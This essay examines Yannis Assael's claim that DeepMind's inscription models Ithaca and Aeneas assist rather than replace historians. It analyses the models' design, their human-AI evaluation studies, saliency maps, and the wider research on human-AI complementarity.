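# Yannis Assael's case for AI that assists historians rather than replacing them

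## What Assael argues, and the work behind it

Yannis Assael is a Greek computer scientist at Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, DeepMind. He and the ancient historian Thea Sommerschield have led the development of several AI models that help scholars read damaged Greek and Latin inscriptions. The best known are Ithaca (2022), for Greek, and Aeneas (2025), for Latin. In papers, talks and interviews, he presents these models as aids to expert historians, not substitutes for them. His statements on the subject are mostly short, and many come from texts he signed with others, so it matters whether each statement is his own, the team's or DeepMind's.

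### The epigrapher's tasks

Epigraphy is the study of texts written on durable materials such as stone, metal and pottery. Greeks and Romans inscribed laws, leases, treaties, epitaphs, love poems and curses. Thousands of these texts survive, many of them broken or worn. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Ithaca, describes three tasks epigraphers perform. Restoration means proposing the missing letters. Geographical attribution means estimating where a text was written, which is often unclear because many stones have been moved, some by traffickers. Chronological attribution means estimating when it was written. Radiocarbon dating doesn't help because it requires organic material.

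To restore a gap, an epigrapher first estimates how many letters are missing from the grammar and the reconstructed shape of the object, then looks for parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording, function or setting. Inscriptions are formulaic, so a good parallel can almost settle what the missing text said. One Athenian text of 361/0 BC has a gap of six letters where the Greek words for "alliance", "assembly" and "treaty between state and foreigner" would all fit, and all three are common in Athenian decrees. The rest of the line mentions the Athenians and the Thessalians and includes the words "for all time", which points to "alliance".

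Finding parallels can take months or years, according to *Gaps in our knowledge of ancient Rome could be filled by AI* (BBC News, July 2025). For a long time scholars relied on memory, and more recently they have also searched digital collections for particular strings of letters. Assael and his co-authors point out that a small difference in the query can hide relevant results, and that neither method gives any real idea of how probable each possible restoration is. Jo Marchant notes in *How AI is unlocking ancient texts* (*Nature*, December 2024) that classicists also tend to specialise in one period and place, and nobody can know every source that might bear on a new find.

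Dating inscriptions is also difficult, and a mistaken rule about the shape of one letter once shifted the history of Athenian imperialism by a generation. Many authoritative collections held that no Athenian public document with a three-stroke sigma could be later than 446/5 BC, so scholars dated a group of decrees about the Athenian empire before that year. In 1990, photo-enhancement and laser scanning confirmed that one text with a three-stroke sigma belonged to 418 BC, forty years after its accepted date. Historians have since moved others in the group to the 420s.

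### From Pythia to a conversational tool

Assael studied applied informatics at the University of Macedonia, took master's degrees at Oxford and Imperial College London, and returned to Oxford in 2016 for a doctorate on a DeepMind scholarship, according to his speaker's biography for the Delphi Economic Forum. Sommerschield was then writing an Oxford thesis in ancient history and struggling with badly preserved Greek inscriptions from Sicily. In 2022, Assael told the technology news site The Recursive that the project began in 2017, when he and Sommerschield discussed the hardest tasks historians face. The Long Now Foundation's undated article *The Codes AI Can't Crack* dates their conversation to October 2019, which is too late, since the pair's first paper came out that month.

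That paper, *Restoring ancient text using deep learning* (2019), which Assael and Sommerschield wrote with her supervisor Jonathan Prag, introduced Pythia, a recurrent neural network, which is a kind of model that processes text as a sequence. Pythia only restored text. The three authors presented the machine as a helper from the start, writing of the ways Pythia could "assist, guide and advance" the ancient historian's task.

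Ithaca followed in March 2022. It uses a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which weighs each part of a text in light of the others. The team trained it on 78,608 Greek inscriptions, filtered from the Packard Humanities Institute's much larger database, and added the two attribution tasks. Ithaca assigns a text to one of 84 ancient regions and gives a probability for each decade between 800 BC and AD 800. The team tested it by removing the disputed Athenian decrees from the training data and then having the model date them. Its average estimate was 421 BC, in line with the recent redating. Ithaca works from transcribed text alone, so it had no information about the shapes of the sigmas.

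Aeneas, released in July 2025, moved the work to Latin and added a search for parallels. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes how the model turns each inscription into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and finds related inscriptions by comparing these lists across a collection of more than 176,000. The model can also use photographs when estimating where an inscription came from, and it can propose restorations for gaps of unknown length. In July 2026 Durham University, where Sommerschield now teaches, announced another tool, which she had built with Assael and his DeepMind colleague Zoi Tsangalidou. It connects Ithaca and Aeneas to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so historians can ask them questions in ordinary language.

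Assael's interests at DeepMind are wider than antiquity. The slides for the talk *Predicting the past with deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2024) include an interlude on a model of DNA sequences that he co-authored and on tests of Gemini's cybersecurity abilities by Phuong and colleagues (2024). Those tests were part of DeepMind's evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

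### The position in his own words

In his early remarks, Assael presented AI as a way to extend what historians can do. Recalling the 2017 conversation, he told The Recursive, "Immediately we saw the cooperative potential between AI and historical research." In *Historians apply state-of-the-art AI to transform the study of ancient texts*, a University of Oxford press release from March 2022, he said that machine learning could support historians "just as microscopes and telescopes have extended the realm of science".

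The comparison with a telescope is helpful up to a point. The telescope changed astronomy without putting astronomers out of work, which is evidently what Assael has in mind. But astronomers draw their own conclusions from what a telescope shows them, whereas Ithaca produces a candidate conclusion of the kind an epigrapher would have reached, which the epigrapher then accepts or rejects. A tool like this could, in principle, replace some of its user's judgement as well as extend it.

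Assael put the case most clearly in a talk at the Hellenic Institute of Advanced Studies on 2 July 2024. One slide, under the question "how to do it?", lists collaboration, explainability, "Synergy - not substitution", accessibility and scalability. The only explanation given for the synergy phrase is "Show collaborative potential". A later slide recommends that AI for the ancient world concentrate on "decision-support" and "human-in-the-loop" work, in which a person takes part before anything is decided. The slides list nine names, though the contact details at the end are Assael's.

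Later in 2024 Marchant quoted him as saying, "The human is in the centre of our design." In July 2025 he told BBC News that a historian cannot assess parallels across tens of thousands of inscriptions in seconds, and that this is where "AI can come in as an assistant". The BBC also reported, in paraphrase, that he called Aeneas a tool to guide historians, not replace them. He added that AI might not get everything right all the time and said, "I don't think historians will work under that expectation".

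The same month, he made a larger claim. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, he called the team's work on Augustus's account of his own deeds "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty, transforming the way we study history". This is compatible with calling AI an assistant, since the telescope assisted astronomers and also transformed astronomy. But the word "assistant" sounds more modest than what he describes, and he does not use it to mean that little will change.

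### Four premises

Taken together with the team's papers, these remarks amount to an argument with four premises.

Assael's argument starts from the premise that a model can search and weigh more texts than a person can. His 2024 slides put the Greek material at about 3.2 million words, which would fill some 8,000 pages and make a book 40 centimetres thick. A determined scholar could read all of it, but no scholar can keep it all in mind and compare a new fragment with every part. Prag, speaking for the historians in the Oxford press release, said that the evidence keeps growing and is "increasingly beyond the scope of individual historians to master".

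Assael says this advantage has limits. When the Long Now Foundation asked him about scripts that nobody can yet read, he answered that deciphering them means matching a small number of characters to the sounds of an unknown language, which suits neural networks poorly because they need a lot of data. The models have an edge where a large body of readable text already exists.

The team contrasts this with what historians know and the models do not. Assael and his co-authors write in the 2022 paper that Ithaca "cannot make choices on the basis of historical and material context". Sommerschield told the Long Now Foundation that an epigrapher has to be an expert in the archaeological setting and the letter forms as well as in the period. The premise that models lack this context seems less likely to last than the one about scale. The models already get some context indirectly, because the dates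 they learn from are partly the work of scholars who had studied the find spot and the object. Aeneas, unlike Ithaca, can also take an image as input. The sentence in the 2022 paper is about Ithaca, and how much context a model lacks varies by model.

Assael's argument also needs an empirical premise, that a historian and a model together do better than either alone. This does not follow from the previous two premises, because the historian might reject the model's good suggestions or accept its bad ones. Assael gives this premise the most weight. "Most importantly," he wrote in a LinkedIn post about Ithaca, the model restores damaged texts with 62% accuracy alone, while historians' accuracy rises from 25% to 72% when they use it. The team reports a similar pattern for Aeneas from a study with 23 historians.

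The last premise is that historians must be able to inspect what the model produces, because a bare answer would give them nothing to set their own knowledge against. *Predicting the past with Ithaca* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022), which announced the model, explains that Ithaca generates several restorations "for historians to choose from using their expertise" and shows which words influenced a prediction.

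Epigraphers print their conjectures between square brackets, and they call the error of treating these conjectures as evidence "history from square brackets". Ithaca's training data includes earlier scholars' restorations, so a critic could object that its suggestions repeat old guesses with a probability attached. In the 2022 paper, the team replies that the charge of circularity would hold only if Ithaca aimed to give a single, objectively true solution. They argue that Ithaca is an assistive tool that offers plausible suggestions for a scholar to evaluate, and that existing conjectures are plausible suggestions too.

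The reply is reasonable, but it makes the human check part of the method. If users began to copy the top-ranked restoration into their editions without weighing it, the objection would fully apply again. The team's defence of the training data therefore depends on people using Ithaca as an aid.

### What "not a replacement" can mean

The phrase can be read as a description of what the tools can do now. Assael's words support this reading. He concedes that the models make mistakes, leaves it to historians to weigh the predictions, and names decipherment as a problem for which the approach is a poor fit. The classicist Eleanor Dickey, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A New AI Can Help Historians Decipher Damaged Ancient Greek Texts*, was blunter. She said in 2022 that people who rely on Ithaca should remember "it is wrong about one third of the time". But such a description can go out of date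 as the tools improve. In 2019 the team had a model for one task in one language. By 2026 it had a system that covers Greek and Latin, analyses whole groups of inscriptions and explains its attributions in prose that, according to Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael in *Conversing with antiquity*, "begins to resemble a piece of epigraphic commentary".

It can also be a design aim, and this reading has the strongest support. "The human is in the centre of our design" describes how the team builds its tools, as does the slide on synergy, which addresses the question "how to do it?" Such an aim commits only the designers. The same slide lists accessibility, and DeepMind offers Aeneas free to researchers, students, teachers and museum staff. Many of those users will not have an epigrapher's training, so they can't bring the expertise that the partnership expects from its human side.

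The claim that AI will assist historians rather than replace them can also be read as a forecast that historians will keep their role. Sommerschield makes that forecast most plainly in the Long Now Foundation's article, saying "AI isn't going to replace human historians". Assael says nothing equivalent in his published remarks. He describes what machine learning could do for historians and how he wants to build it, but neither settles how many historians universities will employ in twenty years or what work they will do.

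Richard Ovenden, who heads the Bodleian Libraries at Oxford, is optimistic about AI's effect on a neighbouring field. He told Marchant that AI is making the work of papyrologists (specialists in texts on papyrus) "more important than it has ever been", because it gives them material they could not otherwise have. The papyrologist Federica Nicolardi expects some 400 columns of new Greek from four scrolls burnt in the eruption of Vesuvius, and says there are not enough specialists to read them. But there the AI creates work for interpreters by making hidden writing visible, whereas Ithaca and Aeneas speed up the interpreting. Assael has not addressed whether that raises or lowers the demand for interpreters.

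## Do historians and the model do better together?

Assael's argument relies on complementarity, meaning that a person and a model together do better than either alone. This is a harder test than whether the model helps. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" for a team that beats the unaided person and "synergy", their term for complementarity, for a team that beats both the person and the AI. Assael also uses "synergy" on his 2024 slide.

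Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same kind of AI advice on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, while the AI alone was again right 73% of the time. The advice improved people's answers on both tasks, but letting the AI decide would have been better for the hotel reviews.

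If historians do better with Ithaca or Aeneas than without it, that is enough to show that they should use it. It doesn't show that they should make the final decision, at least on grounds of accuracy, because a historian who improves a lot with the model's help may still do worse than the model alone.

### The Ithaca experiment

No one can be certain that a restoration of a real gap is correct, because the original letters are gone. Assael and colleagues therefore hid between one and ten consecutive characters of undamaged text and compared each proposed restoration with the original. They tested two graduate students of ancient history who had seven years of training and specialised in Greek history and inscriptions. The students could search Ithaca's training texts for parallels, and they made an average of 50 restorations in two hours. The team also tested them with a ranked list of Ithaca's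 20 most probable restorations.

The team scored the results by top-1 accuracy and character error rate (CER). Top-1 accuracy is the share of gaps for which the first choice matches the original exactly. CER is the share of characters that someone would have to change to reach the original, so lower is better. A six-letter restoration with one wrong letter counts as a failure on the first measure and as an error of about 17% on the second. The team averaged the scores for each gap length, then averaged those ten results, so that a sample with many short gaps would not look better than it should.

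| | Top-1 accuracy | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historian alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Historian with Ithaca | 71.7% | 18.3% |

Historians and Ithaca together did better on both measures than either did alone, which is what complementarity requires. But the famous jump in accuracy from 25% to 72% measures augmentation, the pair's improvement over historians working alone. Copying out Ithaca's first suggestion every time would have produced 36.5 points of that 46.4-point gain, and the historians' judgement added the other 9.9. The character error rate improved by 33.3 points with the model alone and by another 8.0 with historians added. The model therefore accounts for about four fifths of the improvement on both measures.

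The remaining fifth still matters, because Ithaca alone got 38.2% of the restorations wrong and a net gain of 9.9 points removes about a quarter of those errors. The list of 20 suggestions may explain how two people who restored only a quarter of the gaps unaided could correct a model that restored well over half. The right answer was somewhere on the list 78.3% of the time, so in 16.5% of cases Ithaca had found it but ranked something else first. In those cases the evaluators only had to recognise it. Their net gain equals three fifths of those 16.5 points, but the averages can't show how often they chose the right answer from the list and how often they supplied a reading of their own.

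The results table gives no margins of error, but a rough one can be calculated. If the two students made about 100 restorations between them with Ithaca's help, chance alone would give a margin of about nine points on either side of their 71.7%. Their gain over the unaided historian is clearly larger than that, but their 9.9-point lead over the model alone only just exceeds it. The margin would be wider if the restorations were spread unevenly over the ten gap lengths. The students also worked on only a subset of the 7,811 test inscriptions. Averaging by gap length corrects for one difference between that subset and the full set, but texts also vary in difficulty for reasons unrelated to length.

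The historians had two hours for 50 restorations, less than two and a half minutes each, in a field where the search for parallels can take months. Their 25.3% accuracy without Ithaca therefore shows what trained people can do in a hurry, and it makes the gain from using the model look larger than it would be in ordinary research. The time limit may also have made their combined advantage over Ithaca alone look smaller, since a historian with a day to spend on one gap could catch more of its mistakes. Expertise could matter too, as Assael and colleagues rate the evaluators above the average ancient historian but below the field's few established specialists. A specialist might add more than 9.9 points to Ithaca's accuracy, or might trust its list of suggestions less and add fewer.

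A more basic limit is that the gaps were artificial. The experiment hid letters in intact text, so each gap had a known length and clean edges. A real break may also damage the words around it, and its length is often a guess. The experiment also covered only restoration. For place and date, the human comparison came from five annotators who could use only the known distribution of Greek personal names. They chose the right region 21.2% of the time, against Ithaca's 70.8%, and missed the accepted dates by an average of 144.4 years, against Ithaca's 29.3. Nobody tested people and Ithaca together on these two tasks, so the 2022 paper has no evidence that they complement each other on either.

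Assael and colleagues caution in the methods section that the set-up is not a direct comparison between historians and machine learning, because Ithaca lacks the historians' context, and that the two evaluators don't represent all historians. They say they meant to measure the difficulty of the task and the potential for cooperation. In the abstract, however, they describe the result as "confirming the synergistic effect of this research tool". "Confirming" is too strong, because a test with two evaluators can show only that such an effect is possible.

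### The Aeneas study

The study of Aeneas was larger and tested people with the model on all three tasks. According to Google DeepMind, 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions restored, dated and placed texts from a set of 60. They worked first alone, then with either the parallels Aeneas had found or both the parallels and its predictions. The classicist Trevor Evans of Macquarie University, who discusses the study in *AI for the ancient world* (2025), adds that the participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit.

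In restoration, the historians' character error rate fell from 39% when they worked alone to 21% with Aeneas's predictions, which ZME Science reports was better than the model alone. According to the publisher's press release, which appears in Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts*, historians with Aeneas did better than either historians or the model alone in both restoration and geographical attribution.

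The release makes no such claim about dating, and the figures don't support one. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* gives an average error of 31 years for historians alone, 13 for Aeneas alone and 14 for historians with its help. A one-year difference is too small to show that the historians made the dates worse, but they evidently didn't make them better. As with the hotel reviews, this is augmentation without complementarity. DeepMind's own summary is less clear about this, because it says the combination gave the most effective results in "restoring and attributing" inscriptions, and attribution normally includes the date.

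Dating may differ because a historian can test a proposed restoration against the grammar and sense of the line, which quickly rules out many wrong answers, while a text offers fewer ways to tell whether AD 120 is a better estimate than AD 135. Whatever the reason, a historian who wants to keep the final say over dates cannot argue from average accuracy and needs another argument, such as the ability to spot an unusual case.

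Reports of the study often cite two other figures, neither of which measures accuracy. Historians found the parallels useful as starting points for research in 90% of cases, which doesn't mean that 90% of the historians approved of the tool or that 90% of its answers were right. The historians' confidence in key tasks also improved by 44%. They reported that confidence themselves, and people can become more confident in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. Some of the extra confidence was probably deserved, since their restorations did improve. For dates, they could have been just as accurate by accepting the model's estimate.

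The participants' comments show more clearly how the parallels helped them. One told the team that Aeneas had retrieved inscriptions set up by fellow soldiers, "whereas my own search became more narrow", which is a plausible example of a search tool correcting a specialist's habits. Evans also thinks the parallels are the most useful part. He expects Aeneas to speed up preliminary analysis greatly, but says that predicting missing text "probably has the least practical value for research", because a speculative restoration can mislead unwary readers whether a person or a model proposes it. If he is right, the best evidence that historians and the model do better together comes from restoration, the function epigraphers need least, and the evidence for the parallels consists mainly of users' ratings.

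Another difficulty is that the historians saw Aeneas's output only after they had tried the task alone, so any improvement could have come from taking a second look as well as from the model. A control group that took a second look without Aeneas would have separated the two effects, but DeepMind mentions none in its description. Trying the task first may also have helped the historians use the model better than ordinary users would. Earlier research has found that people rely less on AI advice if they must commit to an answer before they see it. A scholar who pastes a fragment into the website and reads the predictions straight away has not committed to an answer first.

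The developers of both models also designed and ran both studies. That is normal for a new research tool, and the historians in the second study were outside experts. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, but there are few so far. Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, told The Debrief that he had given Aeneas about two thirds of a complete first-century inscription from Germany. It identified the style and approximate date and filled in common words, but its restorations of proper names and numbers were "not even close". One inscription proves little, but names and numbers are often what historians most want to recover, and readers can't check them by grammar alone.

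Colavito also pointed out that the user has to transcribe the text and estimate how many characters are missing before Aeneas can start. Users can skip the estimate, but the right answer is then among Aeneas's top 20 suggestions 58% of the time, compared with 73% for gaps of known length up to ten characters. In that sense the score for "Aeneas alone" includes some human work, because the model starts from a text that an epigrapher has read off the stone.

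### Is the result typical?

Most experiments with people and AI have not found complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

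The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. Ithaca's two evaluators raised its score by 9.9 points, even though they were far less accurate than Ithaca and this pattern would predict a lower score.

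The kind of task may explain part of the exception. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people chose from a fixed set of options and, on average, gains when they did open-ended work, though the gains were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Restoration is closer to open-ended work, since the historian can write any letters that fit. But geographical attribution means choosing among 62 Roman provinces, and historians working with the model did better than either alone there too. The experiments also differed so much from one another that the average is a poor guide to any single case. Complementarity therefore needs evidence for each task, and finding it in restoration does not establish it for dating.

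More recent experiments have used much stronger AI, and two of them gave people a short list of candidate answers, as Ithaca does. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with explanations, for questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, so people added only 0.6 percentage points to the model's score, compared with the 9.9 added by Ithaca's evaluators. The improvement came mainly from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, its help made no significant difference.

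Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for people to improve on the AI's answers, but the same difficulty in doing so. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right and the AI wrong 12.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the AI. But when people saw three candidate answers, their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about deception and 16% in a set about values.

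Ithaca's evaluators did far better than that with their list of 20. They were specialists in their own field, while both of these studies recruited participants online. A wrong restoration is also often easier to spot than a wrong judgement about deception. Expertise seems the obvious explanation and would suit Assael's argument, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from the type of participant, and no one has run the Ithaca experiment with non-specialists to see whether the 9.9 points disappear.

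DeepMind researchers have also found that people and AI do better together at fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and the majority view of several human raters 80.6%. Keeping the AI's verdict when it was confident and sending the rest to people raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. Dividing the work this way helped because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. On those 280 sentences (out of 1,918), people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%.

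Jain and colleagues' other finding complicates the Aeneas result. Evidence alone helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they adopted its mistakes, and the benefit disappeared. Aeneas's parallels resemble the evidence in this study and its predictions resemble the verdicts, yet historians did best with both. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues studied the cases where their AI was weakest, whereas the Aeneas study used a general sample on which the model was usually a good guide. On the inscriptions where Aeneas performs worst, historians might do better with the parallels alone. Comparing the two groups of historians on those inscriptions would help check this.

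Practice may also affect how well people and AI do together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its advice and participants also got this feedback, the team tended to do better than either partner alone (*g* = 0.3, though the range of uncertainty included zero). With explanations but no feedback, the team did clearly worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). These comparisons are between different studies, so they can't establish that feedback caused the difference.

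Epigraphers get almost no feedback on real gaps, because the missing letters rarely turn up. A historian can use Ithaca for years without learning which of its suggestions were wrong. Artificial gaps made the 2022 experiment less realistic, but they would be well suited to training historians, who could check Ithaca's suggestions at once and learn when to trust it.

Even with good training, people and a model may not keep complementing each other in the same way. When Jain and colleagues retested their raters after more practice, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer helped them, and the fullest display, with the AI's verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate. Models change too. In July 2025 DeepMind said it was upgrading Ithaca to run on Aeneas, so the 9.9 points were measured with a version that historians no longer use.

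## Design choices meant to keep the historian in charge

Historians can correct a model only if they can check its output. Assael's team therefore designed Ithaca to offer several ranked restorations, assign probabilities to many possible places and dates, and highlight the words that influenced each prediction. Aeneas added a list of parallel inscriptions. The evidence that these choices help historians is stronger for some than for others.

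### From a gap to a ranked list

To restore the missing word "alliance" in the Athenian decree of 361/0 BC (IG II² 116), the user types the surviving text with a dash for each missing letter. Assael and colleagues explain that Ithaca turns each position into numbers representing the letter, the word it belongs to and its place in the text. It uses letters as well as words because damage often leaves only part of a word. Eight transformer blocks then adjust the numbers at each position based on those at the others, and a final layer gives every possible letter a probability at each missing position.

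Ithaca builds a whole restoration one letter at a time. It starts with the position it can predict with the highest confidence, uses that letter to help predict the next, and keeps the 100 most probable partial restorations at each step. The historian sees the top 20. For this gap, "alliance" ranks first, and the two other common words that would fit are also on the list.

Ithaca's list of suggestions is more useful when its first choice is wrong. The team had Ithaca restore all 378 missing characters of the decree in stages and compared the result with the authoritative edition by Rhodes and Osborne. Ithaca's first choice differed from the edition in 45 places, but in every case the editors' reading was among its 20 suggestions. The editors' readings of the lost text are also conjectures, so this comparison measures agreement with experts.

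The probabilities Ithaca shows beside its suggestions depend partly on a setting its designers chose. In training, the team used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer a little below 100% and spreads the rest over the alternatives. They did this partly to stop Ithaca from fitting its training texts too closely and partly to give historians "a smoother distribution of predicted hypotheses". A historian can use the percentages to compare suggestions, but cannot assume that restorations marked 60% are right six times in ten unless someone has checked.

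### What a saliency map measures

As Ithaca restores "alliance" letter by letter, its saliency map highlights "Athenians" and "Thessalians". In announcing the model, Assael and colleagues describe this as Ithaca "focusing" on the words that matter in context. An epigrapher would point to the same two words, but this agreement can make the map seem to explain more than it does.

Schoinaki (2025), in *Improvements to the explanations of Ithaca’s chronological attributions of ancient Greek inscriptions*, a bachelor's thesis that Assael co-supervised, sets out the calculation. Let *F* be the model's score for its prediction and *x*ᵢ the embedding at position *i* in the text. The gradient, ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, measures how quickly the score would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. Ithaca multiplies each number by its gradient and combines the products into one value:

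saliencyᵢ = ‖(∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ) ⊙ *x*ᵢ‖

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, and the double bars mean taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Ithaca does this once for letters and once for words, adds the results and caps the total at 1. A higher total produces stronger shading.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4. The products would be 0.6 and −0.4, and the saliency about 0.72. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a word that lowers the score for a prediction can get the same shading as one that raises it. The shading on "Thessalians" shows that the model's score is sensitive to the word, but not, by itself, that the word favoured "alliance".

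The method also measures only the effect of small changes around the text as it stands, rather than the effect of removing a word. Schoinaki notes that a gradient can fall almost to zero where the model's output has levelled off, which hides the importance of a word that helped produce that output. The shading also looks the same whether a word is influential because of a coincidence in the training texts or for a good historical reason.

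Researchers doubted saliency maps before Ithaca existed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained values inside image-recognition models with random ones. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have depended much on what the models had learned. The result shows that a map can look sensible without revealing much about the model, though it does not discredit every method, since simple gradients passed the test.

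Schoinaki used about 200 inscriptions to test Ithaca's own method of mapping how much each word influenced its dating. Each inscription contained a two-word personal name, such as a king's name and title, that other records tie closely to a single decade. If Ithaca used the name to date the text, a good map should highlight it. In the most strongly shaded tenth of word pairs, Ithaca's method found 22% of the names, compared with about 10% for random picks. The best alternative found 65%. It builds up each word's influence in small steps from a blank starting point and averages the results from three of the model's later layers.

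Only 12% of the pairs that Ithaca's method selected were the names, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Those figures look worse than they are, because most of the inscriptions had only one or two such names, so most of the pairs selected in a longer text had to be something else. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether Ithaca used the names. Schoinaki reduced this problem by focusing on texts that Ithaca had dated correctly, but acknowledges that the test may favor maps that match experts' expectations. A map could score badly for accurately showing that Ithaca relied on something else.

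Even an accurate map might not help historians catch mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the 2025 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict also adopted its mistakes.

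Neither of the team's experiments compared people who had saliency maps with people who did not, so they cannot show whether epigraphers are different. In the 2022 announcement, Assael and colleagues nevertheless present their evaluation as proof that the visual aids help historians understand Ithaca's output. The two historians in the evaluation received the ranked list, so the results support the list but provide no evidence for the maps.

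### Why parallels are easier to check

Aeneas finds parallels by comparing embeddings, which capture something of each inscription's wording, language, date and place, and ranks the matches by relevance. It can find texts that serve the same purpose in different words because it doesn't search for an exact string of letters. In one test, according to The Debrief, it linked a Latin altar to another from the same region without being given any information about the connection.

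A parallel inscription found by Aeneas is much easier for a historian to check than a word it has shaded. Historians can read the other inscription in full, see whether the formula matches, and find out how securely earlier scholars dated it. Checking a shaded word would mean running experiments on the model. A parallel can also be good evidence even if Aeneas found it for a bad reason, because its value depends on the two inscriptions.

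For the same reason, parallels don't explain how Aeneas reached its predictions. DeepMind describes the predictions and the parallels as separate outputs, although The Debrief calls the parallels the examples the model "used to generate its results". Both come from the same underlying model, however, and DeepMind says that the model's embeddings group inscriptions by date far more clearly than those of general-purpose language models. If Aeneas wrongly places a text in the 120s AD, it may therefore also retrieve parallels from the 120s, and a historian could mistake these for independent confirmation.

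Aeneas's list, ranked by similarity, may leave out inscriptions that count against a reading. To test a restoration, a historian needs to look for texts where the same formula continues differently, and the list can only be a starting point for that search.

### Dates as a spread of probabilities

Ithaca spreads its estimate of a date over 160 decades because historians can rarely assign a single year. The dates in its training data are often ranges, so a text that editors date to 300–250 BC gets a probability of 20% in each of five decades, while a text dated to 305 BC gets 100% in one. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the editors' distribution and Ithaca's, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the editors' probability for each decade and *q* is Ithaca's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and grows as Ithaca puts less probability on the decades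 the editors allow.

Giving each decade 20% treats them all as equally likely, though an editor who writes "300–250 BC" may favour the middle of the range. Ithaca can still produce a more precise estimate by learning from similar texts with narrower dates. For one inscription from Delos with that range, Ithaca's probabilities are higher towards one end, and the team suggests that such results could help narrow broad dates.

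A spread of dates also helps the historian see when a single date would mislead. Ithaca's dates are off by about 29 years on average, but the median error is only three years, so at least half are very close and some are far off. A historian who sees only an average date can't tell which kind of text they have. A wide spread or a second peak is a reason to look further, although the model can also give a narrow spread around the wrong date.

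### Learning from earlier conjectures

These displays can make uncertainty visible, but the models learned from scholars' judgements. Assael and colleagues kept editors' restorations in the training texts to give Ithaca more material, which exposes them to the charge of "history from square brackets". They reply that Ithaca only makes suggestions, and that in dating texts it is "no more or less circular in its reasoning than any other scholar", because scholars also date new texts by comparing them with texts that others have dated.

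The comparison with a scholar is fair in that respect, but a careful scholar can give less weight to words in square brackets, which mark editors' restorations. Ithaca takes in letters, words and positions, with no separate input to mark a letter as conjectural. A phrase that editors have often restored can therefore look as well attested as one that masons often carved. A ranked list doesn't show the historian this difference, but the historian can find it by checking the parallels in an edition that prints the brackets.

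The disputed Athenian decrees are the team's best evidence that Ithaca can depart from the scholarship it learned from. The older dates in the database differ from the revised ones by an average of 27 years, whereas Ithaca's estimates for 21 texts differ by only five. Editors traditionally dated the decree recording an oath of allegiance from the city of Chalcis to 446/5 BC, but recent scholars prefer 424/3, and Ithaca estimated 420. For the decree of Kleinias, on the collection of tribute, the old date was 448/7, the revised date is 425/4 and Ithaca's estimate was 424.

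Ithaca could not have copied these dates from the decrees' own entries, because the team had removed those entries from the training data, along with newer editions and duplicates. The result shows that the wording of the other inscriptions contains enough information to challenge an established date. It is weaker evidence that the revised dates are right. If more securely dated Athenian decrees survive from the 420s than from the 440s, Ithaca might favour the later decade when the wording is inconclusive. Testing it on decrees securely dated to the 440s on other grounds would help rule this out.

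The second case is the *Res Gestae*, Augustus's account of his deeds, whose date historians have long disputed. Google DeepMind reports that Aeneas produced a distribution of possible dates with a smaller peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, matching the two main hypotheses. A single average date would have fallen between the peaks and matched neither hypothesis.

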